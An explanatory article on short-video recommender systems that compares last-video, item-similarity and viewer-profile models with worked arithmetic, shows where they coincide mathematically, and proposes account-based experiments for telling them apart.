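# Do short-video recommendation systems learn a viewer's tastes, or only match videos to the last one watched?

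## What is being asked, and how short-video feeds work

A short-video feed is a stream of clips, mostly between a few seconds and a few minutes long, that plays on a phone one clip at a time. TikTok's For You feed is the best-known example; Instagram and Facebook Reels and YouTube Shorts work in much the same way. Software called a recommender system, rather than the viewer, chooses the clips, relying heavily on what the viewer did with earlier ones. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a typical feed on one Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users runs through about 400 videos a day, of which the user watches about 120 for five seconds or more. The question is whether the system uses this viewing to build a lasting picture of what a person likes, or mostly serves more of whatever the person just watched.

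A common complaint suggests that recommendation systems only match videos to the last one watched. Android Authority's *I want the YouTube algorithm to stop doing this one annoying thing* (2025) describes a writer who searched YouTube for how to refresh a pair of leather boots, watched one video, and later replayed it several times while doing the job. For a few days afterwards, roughly half of the writer's YouTube home page consisted of videos about leather, boots or cobbling. The writer had no further use for them and clicked on none, and a little over a week later they were gone. This happened on YouTube's home page, which shows thumbnails, rather than in Shorts, but the complaint is common enough that Axios' *Clean your feed* (2026) still gave readers ways to stop YouTube from offering "the same video, repackaged and retooled over and over".

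The same writer also had the opposite experience. After the writer watched one live clip of The Prodigy, the home page filled with concerts by other artists the writer enjoys, including Nine Inch Nails, St. Vincent and Air. The writer thinks these artists sound nothing like The Prodigy, so similarity in sound cannot explain the recommendations. A profile of the writer's tastes could explain them, but so could a simple record of what other people who watch Prodigy concerts also watch.

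TikTok has a reputation for knowing its audience. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that people have called the speed and accuracy of its inferences "creepy", and 40% of US adult users told the Pew Research Center (2024) that they found their For You page extremely or very interesting. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *TikTok's Secret Sauce* that TikTok runs a standard recommender system, of the kind every large social media platform uses, and that users feel understood because of the app's design.

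### One video at a time

The important difference between a short-video feed and a page of thumbnails is that the feed starts a video before the viewer has chosen it. *Crafting Tomorrow* (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, 2024) compared three layouts on ShareChat, a short-video app with more than 180 million monthly users. In two of them, one showing at most two videos at a time and the other a grid of sixteen, the viewer had to click before anything played. The third was a full-screen scroll like TikTok's, where each video plays automatically and the viewer swipes to get the next.

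A system that shows a page of thumbnails learns little from a video the viewer doesn't click, since the viewer may have rejected it or never looked at it. Luo and colleagues point out that in a full-screen feed, the viewer at least briefly considers every recommended video. Every swipe therefore leaves a signal, which is anything a viewer does that the system can record. Some signals are explicit, such as a like, a follow or a tap on "Not interested". Others are implicit, the main one being how long the viewer watched. Engagement usually means the measurable response as a whole: time watched, likes, shares, comments and follows.

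Saket and colleagues count a view of under three seconds as a skip and a view of more than 98% of a video's length as a successful play. These cutoffs fit how people behave. In two user studies with a TikTok-like player and 500 popular videos, *Dashlet* (2022) found that viewers were most likely to swipe either soon after a video began or close to its end. On most ranked lists, a person clicks or buys one or a few items and leaves, whereas Jeunen (2023), in *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds*, observes that people who like a short video tend to keep scrolling. One session can therefore record many skips and successful plays.

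These signals are rather ambiguous, though. Many systems treat a video as relevant if the person watched more than half of it, and *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) warns that this favours short videos. A ten-second clip watched for six seconds counts as relevant, while a one-minute clip watched for twenty-five seconds does not, even though the viewer spent about four times as long on it.

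The swipe also makes a feed feel more accurate. By Narayanan's figure, people tap the heart on only about 5% of the TikTok videos they view, so much of any feed will be material the viewer does not especially enjoy. After a bad recommendation, a YouTube viewer has to go back to the list, while a TikTok viewer flicks a thumb and hardly notices, so TikTok would feel better even if the two systems were equally accurate. Narayanan offers this as an argument, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to treat a viewer's sense of being known as weak evidence about what the software has stored.

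### From a pool of videos to the next one

The system first gathers candidates. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, this step cuts billions of videos down to several million. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists three kinds of candidate: reels from accounts the person follows, reels similar to those they recently interacted with, and reels from accounts similar to the ones they follow or have interacted with. A lightweight model then trims these to between 10 and 100.

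The system then estimates how likely the viewer is to respond to each candidate video in various ways. TikTok's introduction to its recommendation system includes liking, sharing, finishing, skipping and marking a video "Not interested" among these responses. On the Chinese platform, the inputs to the predictions are the features of the video, the context (location, season, time of day) and the user's embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a viewer or a video, chosen so that closeness between two embeddings predicts a match.

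To rank the candidates, the system combines its predictions into one score, using weights that the platform sets according to its business goals. The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose the system predicts that a viewer will watch one video for 30 seconds, with a 1% chance of a like, and another for 20 seconds, with a 6% chance. If only watch time counts, the first video ranks higher. If a like counts as much as 300 seconds of watching, the first scores 33 and the second 38, so the second ranks higher. A feed can therefore change because the platform's goals have changed, even if the system has learned nothing new about the viewer.

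The platform may adjust the list before sending it to the phone. TikTok replaces some videos when neighbours in the list are too similar, such as when they use the same sound. The Chinese platform's server then sends roughly the top 10 to 20 videos to the user's device. Unless the app reorders this batch while the viewer is watching, the next video was already waiting when the viewer swiped, so it cannot be a reaction to that swipe. Finally, the system records what the viewer did and uses the record to make later predictions.

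Most platforms also deliberately show some unfamiliar videos to learn whether the viewer likes them. This is called exploration, while showing videos the system already expects to work is called exploitation. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) counted a video as exploration when nothing linked it to videos the user had seen before. TikTok (2023) tells users that videos that seem irrelevant to their expressed interests are an "intentional component" of its approach. Narayanan judged that TikTok explored more than its rivals did, and again pointed to the swipe, which lets viewers quickly skip a video they don't like.

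Without exploration, a system that underestimates how much a person likes a category can fail to correct the mistake, because it rarely shows that category and so collects little evidence about it. Luo and colleagues think they observed this on one platform. For a week in spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign of short clips in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, it raised the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The clips were meant to reduce late-night use, but that week the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

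The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, that the campaign exposed this, and that the system then changed what it served them. Because the platform assigned users at random, the rise in use is hard to dispute. The explanation for it is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from logs of what people later saw and played. If it is right, the system had a stable picture of its viewers' tastes that consistently understated some users' interest in celebrity content, and one small push was enough to start correcting it.

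### What "learning a taste" can mean

People disagree about these feeds partly because they mean different things by "learning a viewer's tastes." The phrase may mean only that the system predicts what the person will watch. This sense is the easiest to test, because viewing logs record what people watched, and it is close to what the ranking step computes.

Learning a viewer's tastes may also mean predicting which videos the viewer would say match their interests. Swipe logs don't record that answer, so the platform has to ask. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey inside the feed with the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and a scale from 1 to 5. Meta then trained an additional model to predict the answers because, it said, models trained only on watch time, likes and similar signals tend to recommend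 videos with high short-term value and miss longer-term interests.

The choice of survey question makes a difference. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large platform whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and whether they would return for more like it. For celebrity, technology and fashion videos, users' desire to return was more closely associated with whether the video matched their interests. For motivation, learning and do-it-yourself videos, it was more closely associated with whether the video was worth their time. For example, someone can find a boot-repair video worth their time without being interested in boots.

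In the most demanding sense, learning a viewer's tastes means knowing what they would want on reflection. People have preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of a guilty pleasure, where someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models this kind of conflict mathematically, with rational deliberation determining whether a user engages with a recommendation and impulse determining for how long. An autoplaying feed doesn't fit this model well. Each video is already running, so the viewer hardly makes a deliberate decision to watch it, and the system mostly records the impulsive decision about how long to keep watching. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly claims that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast,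 emotional reactions, and that software trained on them learns reactive patterns at the expense of reflective ones.

It is unclear how far any record of choices could fix this. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) summarises an article by Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani, in which they argue that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. That seems too strong if it means that choices are no evidence at all, since someone who finishes every concert video and skips every cookery video has told us something about what they want. But inferring what people want from what they watch does require an extra assumption that is not in the logs.

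A system can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. If it recommends trashy videos that people would never click on but do watch once they appear, it has predicted viewing correctly but quite possibly failed in every other sense. The Prodigy clip led to recommendations that the Android Authority writer wanted to watch and recognised as a match, but the writer also reported having to resist spending the whole day on them. The boot videos did worse than the complaint suggests, because the writer ignored all of them, so they failed even as predictions of viewing.

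### Three simple models, and the problem of the new account

We can distinguish three simplified designs. A last-video model bases the next recommendation only on the most recent video watched. An item-similarity model scores each candidate video by its similarity to one or more videos already watched. Videos may count as similar because they share a subject or because the same people tend to watch both. A viewer-preference model summarises the person's viewing history in a profile and scores candidates against that profile.

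Even the boot story is not clear evidence for the first design. The boots kept appearing for days, but a pure last-video model should have dropped them as soon as the writer watched something else. That pattern would fit either an item-similarity model that looks back over a week or so, or a profile that gives a lot of weight to a recent search and several replays.

On a new account, the three designs are nearly impossible to tell apart because the system has next to no information about the viewer. This is called the cold-start problem. TikTok invites new users to pick categories such as pets or travel, and shows those who decline a general feed of popular videos. The first likes, comments and replays then trigger an early round of personal recommendations. Suppose a new user skips four clips and watches a fifth, about boots, to the end. A last-video model would recommend more boot videos.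 So would an item-similarity model, which has only one finished video to compare against, and a viewer-preference model, which builds its profile from that same video. All three would produce a feed that narrows quickly in its first minutes, so this narrowing isn't evidence for any one of them.

A company with other products may already hold data on someone who is new to its video feed. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* describes starting a new video feed with user embeddings from a platform's existing models. An automated account, which a program runs with fixed behaviour to test a feed, normally has no such history. Kaplan and colleagues created new TikTok accounts, skipped the question about topics of interest, and ran each phase for 200 videos. An ordinary user would watch that many in half a day, at the rate Luo and colleagues report for the Chinese platform.

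## How the two kinds of model turn viewing into recommendations

Item-similarity models and viewer-preference models both start from a very large table with a row for each viewer and a column for each video. A cell holds 1 if that viewer watched that video and 0 if not. An item-similarity model compares the columns, while a viewer-preference model summarises the rows. The two procedures share much of their arithmetic, although their steps look quite different, and in one common case they produce exactly the same recommendations.

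In a shop, a 1 usually means a purchase. On a feed where videos play automatically, the platform has to decide how much watching counts as a 1. One possible cutoff is the one Saket and colleagues use for a successful play.

### Counting shared viewers

The standard item-similarity method is item-to-item collaborative filtering. Collaborative filtering recommends items based on what many people have done, rather than what the items are like. Early versions searched for people who resembled the customer and recommended what those people had bought. Linden, Smith and York explain in *Amazon.com Recommendations* that this did not suit Amazon, which had more than 29 million customers by 2003, because comparing one customer with all the others took longer as the number of customers grew. They instead compared products with each other in advance.

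Applied to videos, the method starts with one video, say a clip about repairing boots, and counts how many of its viewers also watched each of the other videos. It converts each count into a similarity score and keeps the highest-scoring videos as the boot clip's nearest neighbours. It then repeats the process for the rest of the catalogue.

The conversion matters because a raw count favours whatever is popular. Suppose 400 people watched the boot clip. Of these, 200 also watched a dance clip that has a million viewers, and 120 watched a clip about dyeing leather that has 900 viewers. By raw count, the dance clip is the closer neighbour. The usual correction is the cosine formula:

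s(i, j) = nᵢⱼ / √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of people who watched each video, and nᵢⱼ is the number who watched both. The dance clip scores 200 / √(400 × 1,000,000) = 0.01, and the leather clip scores 120 / √(400 × 900) = 0.2. A score of 1 means exactly the same people watched both videos, and 0 means nobody watched both. The name comes from treating each column of the table as an arrow with one coordinate per viewer. The score is then the cosine of the angle between two arrows.

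Deshpande and Karypis (2003), in *Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, tested an alternative with an adjustable correction for popularity. It divides the share of the boot clip's viewers who also watched the other video by the size of that video's audience raised to a power α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 there is no correction, and the dance clip beats the leather clip by 0.5 to 0.3. As α rises, popular videos lose more of their advantage. The best α varied from problem to problem, so a platform has to choose how much its measure of similarity should favour popular videos. Deshpande and Karypis also gave less weight to people with long purchase records, reasoning that people who buy only a few things are a better guide to which things belong together. On a video feed, the same adjustment would reduce the influence of people who watch almost anything.

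To make recommendations, the system looks up the nearest neighbours of each video in a person's history and removes any the person has already watched. If a video appears on several lists, the system adds up its similarities, then sorts the candidates by their totals. Deshpande and Karypis tested this on nine datasets by hiding one item from each person's record and checking whether it came up among ten recommendations. The method worked better when they first rescaled each item's neighbour list to sum to one, because rarely bought items otherwise had too much influence. With the cosine score, rescaling raised the hit rate by about 2% on average.

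The lookup is quick because the remaining computation depends only on how many items the person has bought or rated. Linden and colleagues report good recommendations from as few as two or three items, but the method can use many more and isn't limited to the latest one. An item-similarity model that adds up similarities over a year of viewing bases its recommendations on that whole year, even though it never stores a description of the viewer.

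### Similar content and shared audiences

Videos can also be similar in content, such as topic, sound or images. Linden and colleagues describe an older method that recommends items with similar content. It might offer a customer who bought the *Godfather* DVDs other crime dramas, other films with Marlon Brando, or other films by Francis Ford Coppola. Linden and colleagues found such recommendations either too general or too narrow. Recommending more boot videos after a boot video has much the same fault.

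The cosine formula doesn't use the videos' content, so similarity learned from which videos the same people watch already reflects other people's tastes. If the Prodigy clip led to the other concerts this way, the recommendations reflected the tastes of an audience, even though they seemed to show insight into the Android Authority writer.

A shared audience does not show what connects two videos. *Relational Collaborative Filtering* (2019) criticizes this kind of similarity as coarse and lacking meaning. Two clips might share viewers because they teach the same craft, or because people of the same age watch both. A system that relies on shared audiences also cannot match a video that nobody has watched yet, whereas one that compares content can match a new video to others as soon as someone uploads it.

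The time window also affects which videos a system links. YouTube's 2010 recommender could count two videos as related when the same person watched both within 24 hours, according to a conference report (*RecSys 2010*). A short window mostly links videos that suit the same occasion. If the system counted everything a person had ever watched, it would also link videos that appeal to the same person at different times, such as concerts in March and cookery in June.

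On a feed, people can only watch what the recommender shows them, so two videos may share an audience partly because the system kept showing them to the same people. A high similarity score then partly reflects the system's earlier recommendations. This is less of a problem in a shop where customers also search and browse.

### Summarising the viewer

The profile in a viewer-preference model is usually an embedding. The classic way to produce one is matrix factorisation. The system gives every viewer and every video a short list of numbers, starting from random values. To estimate how well viewer u matches video j, it takes the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. *Dual-embedding based Neural Collaborative Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2021) writes the score as

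score(u, j) = pᵤ · qⱼ

where pᵤ is the viewer's embedding and qⱼ the video's. A viewer at (0.9, 0.1) and a video at (0.8, 0.2), for example, score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. During training, the system compares these scores with the table and keeps adjusting both sets of numbers until videos that people watched score high and others score low. Nobody tells it what the numbers should stand for. Because a few dozen numbers have to account for thousands of cells, videos with similar audiences end up with similar embeddings, and so do viewers with similar histories.

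Someone who joined after the last round of training has no profile fitted in this way. One remedy is to calculate the profile from the videos the person has watched. An early model of this type, NSVD, gave two people identical profiles if they had rated the same items, even when their ratings differed. The equivalent mistake on a feed would be to treat someone who replayed the boot clip like someone who stopped watching it halfway. A later model, SVD++, combines each user's history with a separately fitted embedding for that user.

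Two-tower models use neural networks for the same purpose. One network, or tower, turns data about the viewer into an embedding, and the other does this for the video. The model combines the two embeddings only at the end, by taking their dot product. The system can therefore compute the video embeddings in advance, then search quickly for those that best match a viewer. Since the video tower can take in sound, images and text, it can also produce an embedding for a video that no one has watched yet.

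YouTube's 2016 network for gathering candidates was much like this design. According to a blog summary of *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), it averaged the embeddings of the videos a person had watched, did the same for their searches, added demographic and geographic information, and passed everything through several layers to produce a user embedding. *Deep Session Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2019) points out that averaging treats all past behaviour equally. Such a model has a profile of the person, but their most recent video changes the average no more than any other.

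### Viewers with more than one interest

Averaging works badly for people with unrelated interests. Suppose a viewer watches comedy, at (1, 0), and home repair, at (0, 1), in equal amounts. The average is (0.5, 0.5). A new comedy clip at (1, 0) and a new repair clip at (0, 1) each score 0.5 against this profile, but a video at (0.7, 0.7), halfway between the two, scores 0.7. The viewer may enjoy that video if it combines both interests, such as a comedy about plumbing. But learned embeddings don't guarantee that a video halfway between two interests will appeal to someone who has both, so the system could end up preferring videos that match neither.

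Unequal interests cause a different problem. If nine-tenths of the history is comedy, the average lies close to comedy, and repair videos score low even though the viewer reliably watches them. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, call the single fixed-length profile a bottleneck. Longer embeddings could represent more interests, but they need more computation and storage and make the model more likely to memorise its training data instead of learning patterns that apply to new data.

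One fix is to give each viewer several embeddings. *PinnerSage* (2020), built for the image-sharing site Pinterest, sorts a user's actions into clusters and represents each cluster by one of its items. Using a real item avoids the midpoint problem, at least within a cluster. In tests on live users, it did better than Pinterest's earlier models, which gave each user a single embedding.

Other multi-interest models learn a fixed number of interest vectors directly from the viewing history. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use them. The system can merge the vectors into one before scoring, or it can score each candidate video against each vector and combine the results, often by taking the highest score. If it takes the highest, a repair video needs to match only the repair vector to score well, however much comedy the person watches.

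During training, a model's vectors can all come to represent the same interest, a problem that researchers call interest collapse. The system then retrieves nearly the same videos with each vector. According to Li and colleagues, a common remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective that pushes the vectors apart. *MIMA* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training on one clicked item at a time, which does little to make the vectors represent different interests. If someone clicks several items in response to one set of recommendations, the model can instead learn to match those items to different vectors. Researchers were still working on this problem in September 2026, which suggests that a platform's use of "multiple interests" is weak evidence that it has successfully separated a viewer's interests.

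The other repair is to build a new profile for each candidate. The Deep Interest Network, which Zhou and colleagues developed for advertising at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, does this by weighting each past action according to its relevance to the item under consideration:

p(j) = Σ a(i, j) qᵢ

The sum runs over the items i in the person's history, and a small neural network calculates the weight a(i, j). In the paper's example, a swimmer sees an advertisement for goggles. The bathing suit she bought gets a large weight, and the shoes on last week's shopping list get a very small one. If the next candidate is a pair of socks, the weights change and the shoes may count for more.

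Zhou and colleagues compared this model with one that pooled the history into a single fixed profile. Their measure, AUC, is roughly the chance that a model ranks an item the person responded to above one the person did not, so random guessing scores 0.5. On Amazon electronics reviews, the fixed-profile model scored 0.862 and this model scored 0.882. On film ratings, the gain was much smaller, from 0.730 to 0.734. Alibaba also ran a live test for almost a month in 2017, in which clicks per advertisement shown rose by up to 10%, though that version included two improvements to training as well. The method may well suit shopping better than video, since people often buy things that go together. Still, the tests make a good case that a fixed profile loses useful information.

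The Deep Interest Network ignores the order of a person's actions. Zhou and colleagues also tried a standard sequence model, which reads the history in order, and found no improvement. They suggest that people jump between interests so abruptly that the order looks like noise. *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2018) describes a more specialised model. One part estimates the person's interest at each step of the history, and another follows how that interest develops, giving more influence to steps that are relevant to the candidate. The paper's reasoning is that a person's intentions can differ greatly from one visit to the next, and that an action may depend on something the person did long before. In such cases the most recent item, the only one a last-video model uses, is a poor guide. A model then needs a long history and a way to find the relevant part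 of it.

Candidate-dependent weights take more computing because the viewer's profile depends on the candidate and can't be prepared in advance. Alibaba's system used them to score hundreds of advertisements per visitor in under ten milliseconds, after an earlier stage had narrowed the choice. A platform with millions of videos can use fixed embeddings to select a small set of candidates, then candidate-dependent weights to rank that set. One feed can therefore combine several of these models, including one that only lists videos similar to a recent one.

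### Where the two kinds of model become the same

The three simplified designs correspond to three ways of scoring a candidate video j:

- **Last-video score:** s(last, j), the similarity between the candidate and the most recent video watched.
- **History score:** Σ wᵢ s(i, j), the similarity between the candidate and each video i in the history, multiplied by a weight wᵢ and added up.
- **Profile score:** p · qⱼ, the dot product of the viewer's profile and the candidate's embedding.

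The history score belongs to an item-similarity model and the profile score to a viewer-preference model. Now suppose that the system measures similarity by the dot product of two video embeddings, so that s(i, j) = qᵢ · qⱼ. Suppose also that the profile is the weighted sum of the embeddings of the watched videos, so that p = Σ wᵢ qᵢ. Then

Σ wᵢ s(i, j) = Σ wᵢ (qᵢ · qⱼ) = (Σ wᵢ qᵢ) · qⱼ = p · qⱼ

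The middle step uses only the fact that adding up the embeddings' dot products with qⱼ gives the same answer as adding up the embeddings first and then taking the dot product with qⱼ. The history score and the profile score are therefore equal for every candidate. The engineers can compare videos one at a time or add them into a profile beforehand. Their choice affects the speed of the calculation, but nobody could tell from the feed which method they used.

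Researchers describe the Factored Item Similarity Model (FISM) both ways, and both descriptions are correct. FISM measures similarity by a dot product and gives each past item equal weight. *Represent Items by Items* (2021) presents it as an item-based method that uses the items a person has interacted with in place of a user embedding. *A Survey on Accuracy-oriented Neural Recommendation* (2021) states that FISM pools those items into a user representation vector.

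Amazon's counting method also fits the derivation, provided it keeps every neighbour and not just the nearest few. Each video's embedding is then its column in the table, scaled to length one. The profile has one number for each other viewer, which grows with every video that viewer and the customer have both watched. The method therefore ranks videos as if it had compared the customer with everybody else, although it never compares people directly.

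The equivalence also holds for a common version of matrix factorisation, even though matrix factorisation fits the profile to the viewer's record instead of adding up videos. This version fits p by least squares to a full row of ones and zeros, with a penalty on large values. For given video embeddings, the best p is A Σ qᵢ, where the sum runs over the watched videos and A is a matrix that is the same for every viewer. The profile score is therefore again a sum of similarities, now with s(i, j) = qᵢ · A qⱼ.

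The equivalence does not always hold. A profile may contain information that isn't in the viewing history, such as location or searches. If a system takes the highest score over several interest vectors, those vectors cannot be reduced to one sum. When the weights depend on the candidate, the derivation still holds for each candidate, but p differs between them, so no single profile describes the viewer. *A Survey on Accuracy-oriented Neural Recommendation* illustrates this with NAIS, an item-similarity model in which an earlier phone purchase should count for more when the candidate is a phone case, and an earlier shirt when it is a pair of trousers.

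A model may also respond to combinations of videos. The history score treats each watched video separately, so it cannot capture what two videos indicate together but neither indicates alone. Deshpande and Karypis addressed this by computing neighbours for frequent sets of items as well as single items. The journal version of *Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* reports further improvements from this where the data were dense and users had many items in common. Neural networks can learn such combinations without listing them.

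When a new account's history holds only one video, all three scores rank the candidates in the same order, provided they use the same dot-product similarity and the video's weight is positive. The history score is then the last-video score multiplied by that weight. The profile score is the same, because the profile is the video's embedding multiplied by the weight. Multiplying every candidate's score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

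A last-video model is also a special case of the history score, with a weight of 1 on the latest video and 0 on the rest. If each video counts for a fraction λ of the one watched after it, raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the model continuously from using only the last video to weighting all videos equally. At λ = 0.99, a video's weight halves after 69 more videos, which takes a little over half a day at the viewing rate on the Chinese platform. Weights can depend on other signals too. A replay might raise a video's weight, and a skip might make it negative, which pushes the profile away from similar videos.

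Feeds differ mainly in how much of a viewer's history the system uses, how it weights that history, and whether the model can generalise beyond close matches. The labels "item-similarity" and "viewer-preference" are therefore a rather poor guide to how a feed behaves.

Whether a system can generalise depends mainly on how it measures similarity. *NPE* (2018) notes that SLIM, a model that learns the similarity of each pair of items separately, can only relate items that at least one user has clicked together. Suppose some people watch boot repair and leather dyeing, and others watch leather dyeing and saddle-making, but nobody has watched both boot repair and saddle-making. A table of shared viewers gives that pair a similarity of zero. Embeddings can still place the two close together, because both have to be near leather dyeing. FISM does this as well. It learns a compressed form of the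 similarity table instead of every entry, as *Deep Item-based Collaborative Filtering for Top-N Recommendation* (2018) explains. So an item-similarity model can generalise without keeping a profile of anyone. In *Item2Vec*, Barkan and Koenigstein (2016) went further by adapting a technique that learns word embeddings from words that appear near each other. Their method learns item embeddings from items that occur together, even when the data do not show which user they belong to.

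### A worked example: four comedy clips and a repair video

Suppose a viewer watches four comedy clips and then a video about fixing a tap. For simplicity, each embedding has just two numbers, the first high for comedy and the second high for repair. (Real embeddings have many more numbers, without such clear meanings.) Each comedy clip is at (1, 0) and the tap video is at (0, 1). The candidates are a stand-up clip at (1, 0), a sketch about a botched repair at (0.8, 0.6), and a repair tutorial at (0, 1). All the embeddings have length one, so the dot product equals the cosine.

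The last-video score compares each candidate with the tap video alone, so the comedy clips have no effect. The tutorial gets 1, the sketch 0.6 and the stand-up clip 0.

With equal weights, the stand-up clip's history score is 4, because it gets 1 from each of the four comedy clips and 0 from the tap video. The sketch gets 0.8 from each comedy clip and 0.6 from the tap video, for a total of 3.8. The tutorial's total is 1. The profile score uses the sum of the five embeddings, p = (4, 1). The dot products of p with the candidates are also 4, 3.8 and 1, so the two methods give the same scores, as derived.

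If each video now counts half as much as the one watched after it, the tap video has a weight of 1, and the comedy clips have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, which add up to about 0.94. The profile becomes (0.94, 1), and the sketch moves into first place with a score of 1.35. The midpoint problem has returned because the two interests have nearly equal weight, so a video that partly matches both scores highest.

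| Method | Stand-up clip | Botched-repair sketch | Repair tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last video only | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Whole history, equal weights (profile 4, 1) | 4 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Whole history, weights halving with age (profile 0.94, 1) | 0.94 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Two interest vectors, highest match | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Candidate-dependent weights, adding up to 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Candidate-dependent weights, not rescaled | 4 | 2.92 | 1 |

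Scores can be compared only within a row. When the model has separate interest vectors for comedy and repair, the stand-up clip and the tutorial tie for first because each matches one interest perfectly, and the sketch comes last.

The candidate-dependent rows use a simplified form of the Deep Interest Network, in which a past video's weight is its similarity to the candidate. If the weights for each candidate must add up to 1, the stand-up clip and the tutorial tie again. The weights pick out the relevant part of the history in both cases, but the scores no longer reflect that the viewer watched four comedy clips and only one repair video. Without rescaling, the stand-up clip leads by 4 to 1. Zhou and colleagues left their weights unscaled to preserve this kind of difference. In their example, a person whose history is 90% clothes and 10% electronics should show a stronger interest in a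 T-shirt than in a phone.

So far, only the last-video score has put the tutorial first outright, but a profile with steeper weights gives the same ranking. If each video counts for at most a third as much as the one watched after it, the profile score also ranks the tutorial first, the sketch second and the stand-up clip last. The viewer's feed would look as if the comedy no longer counted, although all four clips were still in the profile.

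## How a feed's recommendations could tell the two apart

Someone outside the company cannot inspect the model, but can control what an account watches and record which videos the feed recommends next. Such experiments can measure how much the recommendations depend on the last video watched and how much they depend on earlier ones.

### Changing the history or the last video

Suppose one automated account watches 200 comedy clips and another watches 200 home-repair videos. Both then watch the same video about fixing a tap. If the system only matches videos to the last one watched, both accounts should get the same mix of topics. If it learns viewers' tastes, the first account should still get mostly comedy and the second mostly home repair.

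In the reverse comparison, two accounts watch the same 200 videos, then each watches a different final video. A last-video model would recommend different topics to the two accounts. A viewer-preference model that weights all videos equally would recommend nearly the same videos to both, since one video in 201 hardly changes the profile.

Giving two accounts the same history is hard when the feed chooses the videos. Kaplan and colleagues did it on TikTok by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages in which the app reported one account's viewing to TikTok's servers, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. The new account acquired the history without playing any videos. The researchers also found a way to request an account's next 200 videos without reporting that anyone had watched or skipped them. Such reports would have changed the feed they were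 measuring, because watching a topic's videos raises its share of the feed and skipping them lowers it.

The two comparisons together need four accounts. The table gives invented percentages of home-repair videos among the next 100 videos in three imaginary feeds.

| Invented feed | Comedy history, comedy last | Comedy history, repair last | Repair history, comedy last | Repair history, repair last |
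|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last video only | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Profile, all videos equal | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Mixed | 5% | 13% | 36% | 46% |

We measure the effect of the last video by comparing accounts with the same earlier history. In the mixed feed, ending on a repair video instead of a comedy clip raises the repair share by 8 percentage points after a comedy history and by 10 after a repair history, an average of 9. We measure the effect of the earlier history by comparing accounts with the same last video. A repair history instead of a comedy history raises the repair share by 31 points when the last video is a comedy clip and by 33 when it is a repair video, an average of 32. The effect of the earlier history is therefore about 3.6 times that of the last video.

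But the history contains 200 videos, which contribute 0.16 points each on average, so the last video counts for about 56 times as much as a typical earlier one. One stray video can therefore change the feed, even though the viewer's history as a whole matters more.

These numbers also don't show how far back the history goes. Suppose a topic's share rises in proportion to the total weight of its videos, and each video counts for a fraction λ of the one watched after it. The weights of the earlier videos then add up to λ/(1 − λ) times the weight of the last one. If that ratio is 3.6, λ is about 0.78, and the ten videos before the last would account for over 90% of the effect of "history". But a feed that gave the last video extra weight and counted the other 200 equally could produce the same four percentages.

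A researcher could tell these two feeds apart by having every account watch the same block of 50 unrelated videos just before the final one. The effect of the old histories would practically disappear with λ at 0.78, but most of it would remain with equal weights.

### Two interests and one odd video

A third test uses a single account with two interests, comedy and repair. The account finishes every video on either topic and skips everything else, while the researcher records which topic follows which. The percentages below are also invented.

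| Model and video just shown | Next is comedy | Next is repair | Next is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-video model, after comedy | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Last-video model, after repair | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Viewer-preference model, after comedy | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Viewer-preference model, after repair | 35% | 30% | 35% |

Under the last-video model, the next video is usually on the same topic as the last one, while under the viewer-preference model the last topic makes no difference. The useful measure is therefore how much the chance of a repair video changes between a model's two rows, which is 55 points for the last-video model and zero for the viewer-preference model. Finding that comedy usually follows comedy is not enough, because that would happen in any feed that was mostly comedy.

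In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a table like this for accounts interested in gaming and food. Gaming was the most likely next topic even after a food video. Their simplest model assumes that the chances stay constant over time. But if a feed served mostly comedy one day and mostly repair the next, comedy would tend to follow comedy even if the last video had no influence. So they also fitted a model in which the feed can move between phases.

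The fourth test measures how quickly the effect of one odd video fades. The researcher takes two clones with a long comedy history, shows a repair video to one and another comedy clip to the other, then shows both the same series of comedy clips. Under a last-video model, the difference in repair share is large at first and disappears after the next clip. With an equally weighted profile, the difference is tiny from the start and hardly shrinks. A feed between these extremes might show a difference of 8 points at first, 4 after 20 more videos and 2 after 40. The effect would then halve every 20 videos, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.97.

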